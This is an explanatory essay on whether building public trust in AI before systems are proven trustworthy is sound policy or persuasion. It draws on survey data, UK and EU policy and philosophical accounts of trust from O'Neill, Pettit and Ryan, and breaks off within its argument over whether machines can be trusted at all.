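# Building public trust in AI before systems are proven trustworthy: sound policy or persuasion?

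## What the question is and what its main terms mean

Public trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is a population's general confidence in AI and in the companies and officials who run it. It is low in the United States and much of Europe. Governments, think tanks and AI companies often treat low trust as an obstacle to the spread of a useful technology and try to raise it with campaigns, courses, trials and consultations. But nobody has established how reliable many AI systems are, and people disagree about whether building confidence at this stage is sound policy or an attempt to persuade the public of something that may be false.

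The argument for building trust in AI is that if people trust it more, they will use it more, and the benefits will follow. The UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026) makes much the same argument. In it, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, sets out to make Britain the fastest adopter of AI in the G7 and writes that AI will spread widely only "if people have the confidence this technology is safe". The response later states that "Boosting trust is essential to encouraging and enabling AI adoption". Using an OECD estimate of productivity growth, the government puts the possible economic gain at £55 billion to £140 billion of output by 2030.

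Article 1 of the EU's AI Act, the 2024 law that governs AI systems sold or used in the Union, says that one purpose of the Act is to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", alongside protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. European legislators repeated this aim when they amended the Act in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. "Uptake" means adoption, which is also the British goal, but here it applies to AI that deserves trust, and the legislators seem to have assumed that people would use the systems once they were good enough. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* (2026), a short legal commentary, points out that the Act has no explicit goal about people's trust as such.

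American officials have reversed the British argument that trust in AI leads to its use. When the White House (2025) announced new rules for how federal agencies buy and use AI, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer said the government was "increasing public trust through the Federal use of AI".

Either way, people can use AI they do not trust, and using it brings benefits only where it works. Distrust is also not the top barrier in the UK government's own evidence on businesses. In that evidence, 71% of firms named a lack of identified uses as a barrier to adopting AI and 60% named a lack of skills, while ethical concerns ranked lower, alongside high costs and unclear regulation. Firms are not the general public, so this does not refute the premise that distrust holds back use, but it suggests that many non-users would still not use AI if they only trusted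 it more.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

A father has just moved to a country whose language he cannot read. His daughter has a fever, and he uses a translation app on his phone to read the dose on a bottle of medicine from the pharmacy.

If he measures out the amount on the screen, he relies on the app. Reliance means acting on what a system does or says, whether or not you trust it. He may have little choice, because the pharmacy has closed and none of his neighbours speaks both languages. Trust is an attitude, the willingness to be vulnerable to a person, institution or system because you expect it to do what matters to you. The father trusts the app if he knows that a wrong number could hurt his daughter and goes ahead because he expects the number to be right. Trustworthiness means having the qualities that make a person, institution or system deserve trust. For the app, these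 are competence and reliability, meaning that it consistently gets medicine labels right in this language. For people and institutions, they also include honesty and accountability.

Many philosophers would object to the phrase "trusts the app". The philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes trust from mere reliance by the possibility of betrayal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the standard example of an alarm clock, whose owner relies on it but is disappointed, not betrayed, when it breaks. On this view, the father relies on the app and can trust only the people behind it. Computer scientists use the word more loosely. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues, 2021) counts it as trust when a person believes that an AI model will keep to a particular "contract", meaning some stated thing it is supposed to do, and accepts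 being vulnerable if it does not. Politicians and pollsters also use the looser sense, so assessing their claims requires using it too.

The idea of a contract is also useful because it specifies what someone is trusted to do. Philosophers usually treat trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B to do X. The father might sensibly trust his app with a restaurant menu but not with a dose. Without a specified X, "trust in AI" is too vague to be right or wrong.

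Three more terms describe how trust and trustworthiness line up:

- Warranted trust is trust that the trustworthiness of the thing trusted causes, so that it would fall if the trustworthiness fell.
- Calibrated trust is trust whose level matches what the system can do, whatever caused it.
- Misplaced trust is trust in a system that does not deserve it. (Its mirror image, misplaced distrust, is refusal to trust a system that does.)

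Suppose the app is accurate. The father's trust is warranted if it comes from months of checking the app's translations against those of a bilingual colleague, but if he trusts the app because it looks expensive, his trust is calibrated only by luck. In a similar case from Jacovi and colleagues, well-funded developers tend to produce both handsome interfaces and good models, yet a user whose confidence comes from the interface would stay just as confident if the model got worse. Some researchers use "calibrated" and "warranted" as synonyms, but the difference matters for policy. An advertising campaign for a good product may well leave people with about the right amount of trust, and they would keep that trust if the product got worse.

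If the app confuses teaspoons with tablespoons, a father who trusts it has misplaced his trust, and his daughter gets three times the right dose. He may do her as much harm if the app is accurate but he refuses to use it and guesses instead.

### The tool, its maker and its regulator

The father is also dealing with a company and, perhaps, with a public authority that oversees medical software. He can trust the app to read labels because he has checked it himself, and still not trust the company, which can change the app overnight or keep his photographs of the family's prescriptions. He can also distrust both and use the app anyway, because he believes the regulator would have taken a dangerous app off the market. Most people rely on regulators in roughly this way when they take medicine whose chemistry they have never examined.

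Each of these judgements needs its own kind of evidence. People can judge the tool by its test results, the maker by its motives and past conduct, and the regulator by its independence, expertise and power to punish. When a company publishes excellent accuracy figures, it gives people a reason to trust its product with one task, but hardly any reason to trust its promises about their data.

Surveys show the same distinction between using AI and trusting the institutions responsible for it. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US polling organisation, questioned 5,119 American adults in February 2026 for Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues' *Americans and AI 2026*. According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), 49% of them used chatbots, 59% distrusted companies to manage AI responsibly, and 67% did not trust the government to regulate it. These figures imply that at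 least 16% of adults use chatbots but do not trust the government to regulate AI, and the true overlap is probably much larger. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) gathered surveys from both sides of the Atlantic in which people also distrusted the technology executives promoting AI. A campaign that shows people how well a chatbot works would not reduce this distrust, and may increase it if the executives front the campaign.

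### What the polls show, and what they measure

Pew has asked Americans since 2021 how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), published in August, gives the latest figures, from a survey in late June.

| Answer | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
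| Both in equal measure | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Nearly all of the change in opinion came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and its rivals reached a mass audience, and the overall trend has been close to flat since. On more specific questions, opinion is still getting more negative. Pew ran a follow-up survey of 5,273 adults between 12 and 18 October 2026. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Gottfried, Anderson and Park, 2026) found that more people now worry that AI is moving too fast. The share expecting AI to harm the environment and schooling over the next twenty years also rose sharply, driven by young adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported similar unease in a separate AP-NORC poll, in which eight in ten adults wanted the US government to prioritize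 keeping AI under human control.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five US surveys to see how far views of AI depend on the wording of the question. Roser left out opt-in polls, which anyone can sign up to answer, because they can go badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew found 3% using a randomly recruited panel. The wording did affect the results. When pollsters offered a middle answer, many people chose it, and the positive share was only 9% in both Pew's and Gallup's surveys. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34% said good and 55% said harm. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, so that overall finding is more reliable than any single percentage.

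Attitudes differ in other countries. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, reports 2025 survey data from more than 30 countries. Optimism was very high in Indonesia and China and among the lowest in Japan. India and Nigeria ranked highest both for trust in AI and for the share of workers who deliberately use it, while the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Germany ranked low on both. This pattern is consistent with the policy premise that trust leads to use, but it is equally consistent with use leading to trust, as Barbaccia supposed, or with something else, such as a younger workforce or faster growth, encouraging both. A comparison of countries at one moment cannot separate these explanations.

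A more basic difficulty is that "more concerned than excited" does not measure trust. TechSpot's *Pew survey* (2026) reported that 71% of Americans in the same survey expected AI to leave fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% two years before. Someone with that worry may think that AI works all too well, in which case proof of reliability would make them more concerned. Some pollsters come closer to measuring trust. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) found in its 2025/2026 public survey that 74% were concerned that information from AI might be inaccurate, which is a worry about competence. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) covers trust by name.

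National polls also reflect little experience with the systems in question. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans whether they ever ride in driverless cars, 5% said yes and 93% said no, so public opinion of these cars rests mostly on what people have heard about them. Respondents risk nothing by answering and, unlike the father with the medicine bottle, do not have to make a decision. Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust exists only where a person has something to lose, and that asking people whether they trust a model with a trivial task does not measure trust.

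Opinion also varies with the task, which general questions don't show. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found that 60% of US adults were uncomfortable with AI for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. Of the tasks listed, people were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to it deciding insurance claims, and they largely wanted a human to review its work. These answers suggest that people are weighing what could go wrong and who would catch it, rather than simply fearing technology.

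No poll can show whether public distrust of AI is misplaced, because that depends on how trustworthy the systems are, which a sample of citizens cannot establish. Experts are far more hopeful than the public. In Stanford HAI's figures, 84% of them expect AI to benefit medical care over the next twenty years, compared with 44% of US adults. This gap is not good evidence of public ignorance, because both groups were making forecasts and many AI experts work in the field whose prospects they were judging.

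### Five activities that go by the name of building trust

"Building trust" can mean advertising, education, trials, rules or public participation, and the British and European programmes contain some of each.

Advertising and messaging aim to change what people believe or feel about AI. They don't change the systems themselves. A mild example is the UK's new Pro-Worker Adoption Prize, which will "recognise, reward and celebrate" organisations that use AI in ways that support their workers.

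Education helps people use AI and judge it. The UK government wants to train 10 million workers by 2030 and had delivered over 1.7 million courses by April 2026. The EU first required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it. In July 2026 it amended the rule to require only that companies take measures to support that understanding, partly to spare small firms the burden. Good teaching need not raise trust, since a worker who learns how chatbots invent facts should trust them less for some purposes.

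In a trial, real users work with a system while someone records the results, which may be unfavourable. British firms can apply for grants from a £100 million fund to test AI tools in live operations, and a planned AI Growth Lab will run similar tests under regulators' supervision, starting with legal services.

Enforceable rules apply to AI systems and their makers. The AI Act bans some practices, sets requirements for high-risk systems and provides for authorities to monitor the market. Britain's AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium will write guidance and best practice for assurance, which means testing and certifying systems and telling others the results. Such guidance is not an enforceable rule unless someone has the power to act when a system fails a test.

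Participation gives members of the public a say in whether and how an organisation uses AI. Nesta, a British innovation charity, asked a group of people to examine Magic Notes, an AI note-taking tool for social workers. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Think Digital Partners, 2025) reports that, after discussion, 74% judged that the tool's benefits outweighed its risks. At the start, only 13% had been satisfied with the way social care currently works, but that figure does not measure support for the tool, so the two figures do not show a rise. Nesta also recommended consent protocols and continued monitoring. Kathy Peach, who directs the centre responsible, said the process "helps build confidence and trust". That is an awkward benefit, because if organisers convene a panel to win support, they will count a rejection of the tool as a failure, even though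 it would be a legitimate result for a panel meant to find out what people want.

Whether building trust early is sound policy or persuasion may therefore depend on the activity. Trials have to come before proof of reliability because they are one way to get it. Advertising a system's reliability at that stage means asking people to believe a result that nobody has yet.

### Three positions

Supporters of building public trust early, including the Tony Blair Institute in *What the UK Thinks About AI*, argue that distrust itself does harm because it slows the adoption of tools that work and would benefit people. They think governments should raise public confidence now, while developers continue to make the systems trustworthy.

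Others would put trustworthiness first. They think that asking people to trust a system before anyone has shown that it works means asking them to accept a risk they cannot see, and that developers should supply the evidence and let trust follow.

A third group doubts that policy should try to change public attitudes to AI at all, since ordinary people cannot inspect an AI system and should not have to. They would rely on regulators, auditors and courts with the power to stop a bad system, and they value some public distrust because it pushes those bodies to keep doing their jobs.

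## The case for building public confidence early

The Tony Blair Institute, the think tank founded by the former British prime minister, gives the fullest statement of this position in a September 2025 paper subtitled *Building Public Trust to Accelerate Adoption*. The Institute wants people to understand what AI can do for them, know its realistic risks and feel able to influence how others build and use it, rather than accept it uncritically. It calls the result "justified trust", which requires good intentions from those who deploy AI and systems that work as expected. It accepts that no government can achieve this "simply through marketing or persuasion".

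In Margetts and Mökander's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust* (2025), Jakob Mökander, who directs science and technology policy at the Institute, said that most people have no wish to learn how language models work and want "reassurance that the technology is safe to use and works in their interests". Giving that reassurance is fine when the technology is safe, but it is harder to justify when nobody yet knows whether it is.

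### The survey and the five recommendations

Ipsos, a polling company, questioned 3,727 UK adults for the Institute between 30 May and 4 June 2025. Ipsos recruits its panel through random postal invitations and gives devices and data to members who have no internet access. An ordinary online poll leaves out many of the people least likely to use AI.

Nearly half of the sample had not used generative AI (tools such as ChatGPT that produce text or images) in the previous year. When Ipsos asked what stood in the way of using it, the most common answer was a lack of trust in AI content (38%), followed by privacy (32%) and ethics (28%). Fewer people named cost (15%) or a lack of access (3%).

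The 38% figure is the Institute's main evidence that distrust holds back adoption, but it covers only distrust of what chatbots produce. The Institute itself calls this scepticism "rational", because developers' claims often rest on laboratory results. Younger people are keener on AI than older people but cited this distrust more often, and it was a significant concern even among people who use AI every week. So many of the 38% are probably people who use chatbots and check the output. For people over 55, the biggest barrier was a lack of interest, and more trust would not give them a reason to start.

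The Institute makes five recommendations to the British government:

1. Talk about particular uses that people care about. Ministers should say that patients will get an appointment nine days sooner, and leave out the percentage by which a scheduling algorithm has improved.
2. Test AI in real public services, starting with small pilots that include vulnerable groups, and publish what failed as well as what worked.
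3. Give existing regulators more money and expertise, and support a market in auditing and certification. The Institute thinks the £10 million set aside for regulators so far is too little, but it opposes a single all-purpose AI law.
4. Train workers to use AI in their own jobs and to recognise its typical mistakes.
5. Let people see AI at work, through open days at hospitals and councils, televised lectures and a national centre with exhibits.

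Most of the Institute's proposals go beyond public relations, because published trials and better-funded regulators would expose bad systems as well as confirm good ones. The Institute disagrees with people who put trustworthiness first mainly about timing. It rejects pausing the government's AI plans until attitudes shift and wants ministers to make the case for AI now, while many regulators still lack the expertise to check it.

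The Institute defends this by comparing AI with vaccines, whose uptake rose after public-health campaigns showed people the benefits. But a health service normally promotes a vaccine after clinical trials and a regulator's approval, so the comparison supports campaigning for AI systems that have passed an equivalent test. Promoting AI without such a test can go wrong. The Institute suggests that ministers celebrate British successes in AI, and its first example is Babylon Health's work with the National Health Service, although Babylon had collapsed two years before the paper came out.

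### The cost of leaving useful systems unused

The Institute's central argument is that turning down useful AI systems leads to real but unseen losses, and that distrust causes some of them. If a hospital decides against a system that would have shortened its queue, the patients who wait longer never find out, whereas when an AI system harms a patient, there is a victim and perhaps an inquiry.

The argument is that some AI systems already do a job better than the people or procedures they would replace, but distrust keeps some people and organisations from using them. They miss out on the improvement for as long as the distrust lasts, so they benefit more if a government raises confidence sooner. The Institute adds that AI should be compared with what happens now, since human officials also make mistakes. It imagines a benefits office that uses AI to cut its processing time from eight weeks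 to three, with the same accuracy and greater fairness. If the office holds out for a system that never errs, every claimant in the meantime waits five weeks longer for money. The Institute regards the small market for genetically modified crops in many countries as a similar loss.

For a system that works, this argument is strong, and people who oppose building trust early should admit that waiting has a price. For a system that may or may not work, the answer depends on the odds and the stakes. Write *p* for the probability that the system works, *B* for the benefit if it does and *H* for the harm if it does not. Using it is worthwhile on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, or in other words when

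*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*).

If a system's failure would do as much harm as its success would do good, relying on it is worthwhile when it is more likely to succeed than fail. If failure would do nine times as much harm as success would do good, users need to be more than 90% sure that it will succeed. A tool that suggests appointment times could meet this standard with little evidence, because a patient can reject a bad suggestion. An app that reads medicine labels for a parent needs far more evidence.

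The calculation applies to one system at a time, whereas a campaign to raise trust in "AI" covers all of them. People who trust AI more in general will use more tools, both good and bad. Some people already rely on AI too much. The Institute cites research by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which two-thirds of employees admitted relying on AI output without checking it, and more than half said using AI had led them to make mistakes at work. Raising these people's trust would make their overreliance worse, which is presumably why the Institute wants training to cover AI's failures.

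### Whether use and trust feed each other

The Institute thinks trust in AI grows through a "self-reinforcing spiral", in which people who trust AI use it more and people who use it come to trust it more. Among people in work, 56% of those who had not used generative AI in the past year saw it as a risk to society, compared with 26% of those who used it at work every week. If the Institute is right, a small push at the start would have large effects later, which would give governments a reason to build trust early rather than leave the matter to companies.

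Like the comparison between countries, the survey shows only a correlation, and people may use AI because they already like it. The Institute concedes that the relationship is "potentially circular", and warns in an appendix against treating its results as evidence about the effect of any policy.

The pollster did try to rule out some alternative explanations. In a regression that controlled for age, gender, education, income, occupation and ethnicity, weekly users were still 20% more likely than others to see AI as an opportunity for society. But the regression could not control for influences the pollster didn't measure, such as a liking for gadgets or a boss who makes AI pleasant to use. It also could not show whether the use or the opinion came first.

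People who dislike AI also stop using it, and this alone could produce a gap like the one the Institute found. Suppose that 100 workers all tried a chatbot two years ago, and that 40 of them thought AI was a risk to society. If 30 of those 40 then stopped using it, but only 10 of the other 60 did, a pollster today would find that 75% of non-users and 17% of users see AI as a risk, even if nobody had changed their mind.

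The Institute nevertheless writes that the link matters "regardless of causality", because adoption might create its own momentum. That cannot be right, because adoption creates momentum only if use changes attitudes. If attitudes determine use but use doesn't affect attitudes, persuading sceptics to try a chatbot won't make them less sceptical.

National trends give the spiral little support, though they don't settle the matter. The Institute reports other British research in which concern about uses of AI grew after 2022/2023 while belief in its benefits stayed level, and it concludes that familiarity "is not automatically breeding acceptance". Americans also became more worried as chatbots spread, and Pew has recorded no recovery since. Using AI may have made individuals more confident while news about jobs or deepfakes frightened everyone, in which case opinion would have been even worse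 if people hadn't used it. Experiments have tested whether familiarity raises trust.

Even if the spiral is real, it would not favour getting people to use AI as soon as possible, because a spiral can also run downwards. The Institute says that new users' first experiences need to be positive and produce reliable results, since these impressions determine whether confidence grows or "doubt hardens". A government that believed this would choose carefully which systems people used first and would want to know that those systems worked, which is also what someone who put trustworthiness first would advise.

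### Why a government needs public consent

People who distrust ChatGPT can choose not to use it, but people claiming benefits cannot opt out of the software that a welfare office uses to look for fraud. The Institute calls the first situation active use and the second passive exposure, and its argument about consent is most persuasive for passive exposure.

A state that uses AI to make decisions about people exercises power over them, usually without asking each one. In a democracy, this can last only if enough people accept it. If they don't, voters can remove the government, courts can stop the system, and citizens may withhold the information that public services depend on. So a government that wants to use AI in hospitals and benefit offices has to win public support, and it makes sense to start before the systems arrive. The Institute's example is SyRI, a Dutch government system for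 detecting welfare fraud. A court ruled that SyRI had combined people's data unlawfully and warned of a "chilling effect" if citizens lost confidence in how the state handled their information.

*Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership*, a commentary published by the Tony Blair Institute in July 2026, treats public consent as increasingly urgent. "Techlash" is its word for the popular reaction against AI. In February 2026 hundreds of people joined an anti-AI protest in London, whose organisers had attracted a few dozen there a year earlier. In the Institute's polling, 45% of UK adults saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity for society, while 16% saw it as more of an opportunity. Politicians had started to respond with restrictions. Limits on grid connections had held up new data centres around Dublin, some American legislators had proposed a national moratorium on building them,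 and a growing number of local governments had passed their own restrictions. The Institute thinks such measures do little to address the worries behind them and drive investment elsewhere. It fears that AI could stagnate as nuclear power did for decades, partly, in its view, because of public anxiety after accidents.

The commentary's main practical advice is to begin with small successes. Governments should choose narrow uses of AI that many citizens will notice and that staff can add to existing systems. They should avoid uses that would force them to resolve difficult ethical questions first, and they should be honest about what AI cannot yet do. These early successes would earn the "political capital" for more ambitious changes, including a redesign of government around digital technology.

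This way of running a programme has a lot to recommend it. Small projects do less damage when they fail, and officials learn from them. The Institute also wants a system of testing, certification and redress, on the ground that trust "cannot rest on promises of responsible innovation alone". But picking popular uses to win support for less popular ones raises the question of whether the persuasion is fair. A simpler problem is that the plan depends on public confidence carrying over from easy uses to hard ones. If an AI system books appointments well, citizens have some evidence that the department can manage a technology project, but almost none that another system will judge disability claims fairly.

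The commentary also may not be seeking consent in the strict sense. The Institute writes that "retreat is not a viable option" and that leaders must decide how to govern the transition to AI, not whether to take part in it. People who are not allowed to refuse can acquiesce, but they cannot consent. The argument could still hold for particular uses of AI. Even if a country cannot opt out of AI altogether, it can refuse to use AI to score welfare claimants, and a government willing to accept that refusal can sincerely ask for consent. The 2025 paper is closer to this view, saying that people should learn what remains under human control in each system and how to appeal against its decisions.

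### The harm that misplaced distrust does

Refusing to trust someone who deserves it harms that person and is also a waste. In *Humble Machines*, Knowles, Richards and colleagues (2022) describe AI systems that harm members of the public in this way, by wrongly treating honest people as untrustworthy. They argue that this is part of the reason the public distrusts AI.

Their argument begins with how an organisation sets the threshold for a decision. Suppose a lender loses nine times as much on a default as it earns from a good loan. By the arithmetic above, it should lend only to people who are more than 90% likely to repay. If 100 applicants each have an 85% chance of repaying, the lender turns them all away, including about 85 who would have repaid. The lender's accounts show no mistake because they leave out what the rejected applicants lose.

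Such refusals can do great harm. Knowles and colleagues describe how officials in Indiana automated welfare decisions to remove undeserving claimants. Thousands of people lost benefits they were entitled to, and some could no longer afford food or vital medicine. People treated this way tend to resent the system and, by extension, AI in general. Better accuracy or clearer explanations may not win them back, since people who feel contempt stop looking for reasons to trust. Knowles and colleagues therefore call public distrust of AI "warranted". They still share the Blair Institute's worry, because they think a society cannot thrive if its people distrust an important part of its infrastructure. But they would respond by changing the systems, giving more weight to the harm of wrongly rejecting people and passing uncertain cases to a human.

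One part of their analysis does help the case for early trust. A lender learns that it trusted the wrong person when that person defaults, but it doesn't learn that it turned away someone who would have repaid, because that person never gets a loan. Something similar can happen when the public judges AI. People who use a bad translation app may well notice its mistakes, but people who refuse to use a good one don't find out that it works. Misplaced distrust is therefore less likely to be corrected than misplaced trust, and it can last indefinitely.

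Misplaced trust does not reliably correct itself. It does so only if the people who suffer from an error can recognise it and make someone listen. The British Post Office trusted faulty accounting software for years, and more than 700 people who ran its branches faced prosecution over shortfalls the software had reported. They knew the software was wrong but could not prove it.

Knowles and colleagues suggest that a lender or employer should sometimes accept people who fall just below its threshold and see how they do. The same reasoning is a good argument for small trials of promising but unproven AI systems. It doesn't justify a campaign to build public trust, because a few willing users can supply the missing evidence even if national opinion stays the same.

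Distrust also harms people who never encounter a faulty system. Bareis (2024), in *The trustification of AI*, explains that people who trust can stop checking and put the effort into something else. When distrust spreads, they have to start checking again, and suppliers and regulators lose their reputations. But not checking benefits people only while the system works.

### Trusting someone in order to make them trustworthy

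In all the arguments so far, trust should match trustworthiness. Some philosophers think that trust can also create trustworthiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of parents who lend a teenager the family car, suspecting that the teenager may abuse their trust but hoping that it will encourage more responsible behaviour in time. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust, a term that goes back to Horsburgh's *The ethics of trust* (1960). Carter's *Therapeutic trust* (2022) gives a similar case, in which someone leaving town for the weekend puts a 16-year-old nephew in charge of the house and pets, although a reliable friend could have done it. The friend is the better choice if the aim is to keep the pets fed, but the nephew may be better if the aim is to make him more responsible.

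Philip Pettit's *The Cunning of Trust* (1995) explains how trust might encourage trustworthy behavior. People want others to think well of them. When you trust someone, you show that you think them trustworthy, and they can keep your good opinion only by living up to it. The "cunning" is that this works even on people with no special virtue, as long as they care what you think. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes a related account by the philosopher Paul Faulkner. When a speaker sees that a listener depends on them for the truth and expects to hear it, the speaker gains a reason to tell it, which makes honesty more likely.

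If being trusted also helped to make AI companies and public agencies trustworthy, waiting for proof before trusting them could be a mistake. The public would be like a parent who refuses to lend the car until the teenager has a record of careful driving. But trust has this effect only on those who notice it, care about keeping it and can change their behaviour in response.

A company can meet these conditions, since its managers follow its reputation closely and customers can leave. But it only needs to appear trustworthy. Faulkner observes that speakers do best when their audience believes whatever they say and they remain free to lie. Likewise, a company does best when its customers trust it and it remains free to act as it likes. Trust will therefore improve its conduct only where customers would find out about a betrayal. General trust in AI is an even weaker incentive, because a firm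 that abuses it keeps all the profit but shares the loss of reputation with its competitors. Trust is more likely to improve the conduct of a named public agency with a single job, especially if its staff take pride in the work and its minister has to face voters.

It is doubtful that trusting an AI model makes it more trustworthy. A program that reads X-rays gives the same answer whether or not the hospital trusts it. A chatbot may respond differently to a user who writes that they trust it, but it would be a large further assumption that the chatbot wants to protect its reputation. People's use of a model can also help its developers improve it, by bringing in revenue and reports of errors, but people who use the model without trusting it contribute just as much.

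Carter points out that a therapeutic purpose does not make every act of trust a good one, even when the trustee is suitable. The parents in the example are risking their own car on a teenager they know, and they can take back the keys. A government that encourages people to trust AI is often risking someone else's benefits or health. The parents also know that the teenager may let them down. People convinced by a campaign that AI is reliable lack that knowledge, so they are acting on a belief that may be wrong rather than offering therapeutic trust.

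Parents can buy extra insurance for a teenage driver and still trust the teenager, because insurance limits the damage from a crash without controlling the driver. Similarly, a government could offer compensation to people harmed by an AI system and a right to appeal against its decisions from the first day of a trial. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the teenager in a second car probably isn't compatible with trust. Inspecting an AI company's systems looks more like following in the second car, and it might weaken the company's sense that the public trusts it. But inspection would also catch failures that compensation only covers afterwards.

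## The case for making systems trustworthy before asking for trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks that raising public trust is the wrong aim. She argued this in the BBC's Reith Lectures, excerpted in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), and again in a 2013 talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* Her examples are doctors, teachers and banks, but the argument applies to AI with little change.

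### Why more trust is the wrong aim

In the talk, O'Neill gives the example of Bernard Madoff, the American financier who stole his clients' savings. His clients trusted too much, and a campaign to raise confidence in financiers would have made things worse. O'Neill wants "more trust in the trustworthy, but not in the untrustworthy".

A government that adopted this aim for AI would count how often people use tools that fail and how often they avoid tools that work. It would stop tracking the share of people who say they trust AI.

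O'Neill does not recommend general suspicion. In her lecture *Trust, Trustworthiness and Audit*, she criticises parents who refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because they wrongly thought it more dangerous than measles. The Tony Blair Institute, which writes of "justified trust", could agree with her so far.

She also doubts that people trust as little as they tell pollsters. People who say they distrust water companies and drug makers still drink tap water and take medicines, although they could buy bottled water or refuse the drugs. O'Neill takes this as evidence that they do trust these suppliers. Where people cannot opt out, she thinks their behaviour is poor evidence either way. By this test, the many Americans who choose to use chatbots trust them more than they admit. A benefits claimant whose file goes through fraud-detection software has not shown any trust, because the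 claimant did not choose the software. But the test overstates trust in chatbots, since a person can use one every day and still check everything it produces.

### What people have to judge

O'Neill would decide whether to trust someone by asking whether they are competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. Some of her friends are competent and honest, but she would not trust them to post a letter because they forget things. Others are sure they can do things they can't.

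With the translation app, people would have to ask whether it still reads labels correctly in poor light or after an update, and whether the company also published the tests that went badly.

O'Neill thinks that talk of "rebuilding trust" gets things backwards: "You can't rebuild what other people gave you." Taken literally, this is too strong, because swindlers produce trust all the time, as she knows. But in the auditing lecture, she adds that trust is valuable to the people who give it only if they place it well, whereas misplaced trust can be valuable to someone who wants to dupe them. So a company can improve its product and offer evidence, but it should let the people who will suffer if the product fails decide whether to trust it.

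The evidence also has to be usable. O'Neill trusts the shop where she buys her socks because it has made itself vulnerable to her by refunding returns without asking questions. She doesn't need to know how it chooses its suppliers, and a long report on that would probably help her less than the refund policy does.

An AI company could similarly promise to pay for any harm its app's mistakes cause. A father who knows nothing about machine learning could understand that promise, but it would be weaker evidence than the refund. Anyone can see a hole in a sock, but the father may never find out that the app misread the dose, and payment would not undo an injury to his daughter. A guarantee also shows only that the company is confident, and the company may be as wrong about its abilities as some of O'Neill's friends. A small firm can also promise more than it is able to pay.

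Even good evidence may not persuade people. O'Neill compares conscientious professionals to Cassandra, the prophetess in Greek myth who told the truth and wasn't believed. Someone who puts trustworthiness first can therefore accept that a system may need explaining, and even promoting, once there is evidence that it is trustworthy.

### Whether a machine can be trusted at all

Some critics go further than O'Neill and say nobody should ask people to trust AI, however good the system, because a machine is not the kind of thing one can trust.

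Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, was a member of the 52-person expert group that wrote the European Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. When the guidelines came out in April 2019, he attacked them in a newspaper article, extracts of which appear in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. He called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because, he argued, only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He also warned that good, robust AI would make an untrustworthy company more effective at behaving badly. He still thought the guidelines were the best in the world.

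Metzinger also called the trustworthy AI story "a marketing narrative invented by industry, a bedtime story for tomorrow's customers", in a passage quoted in Freiman's *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (2022), a survey of the dispute. According to Times Higher Education, he accused companies of "ethics washing", or cultivating ethical debates to delay regulation.

Whether industry used the phrase for marketing is a separate question from whether it makes sense. Freiman tried to trace the term's origin but could not, so the claim that industry invented it remains unproven. In an interview with the German academic magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021), Metzinger himself called the basic European idea exactly right and suggested that Europe could promote "Trustworthy AI made in Europe" alongside climate protection. He seems to have objected more to the vague rules behind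 the slogan than to the slogan itself.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson reached a similar conclusion from a different argument in *No One Should Trust AI* (2018). She defines trust as a relationship between peers, in which one believes the other's promises without knowing for certain what the other will do, and software is not a person's peer. She adds that nobody should need to trust AI, because engineers can build it so that investigators can find out what it did and hold the people behind it accountable.

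The most detailed version of the argument is Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020), which compares three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trusting someone means predicting that they will do what you need. On the affective account, you also expect them to act out of goodwill towards you. On the normative account, you expect them to do what they ought to do, and you can blame them if they don't. Ryan accepts that people can predict what AI will do, but he does not think prediction amounts to trust.

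He supports this with an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They may know this and confidently predict that he will keep treating them well, but they do not trust him. If he began treating them badly, he would disappoint them but not betray them. So trust seems to depend on the other party's motives as well as their conduct.

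The argument can be put as follows:

1. To trust someone is to rely on them and to expect that they will act out of goodwill or a sense of obligation.
2. So only something capable of goodwill or a sense of obligation can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.
3. Today's AI systems are capable of neither.
4. So AI systems are neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, only more or less reliable.

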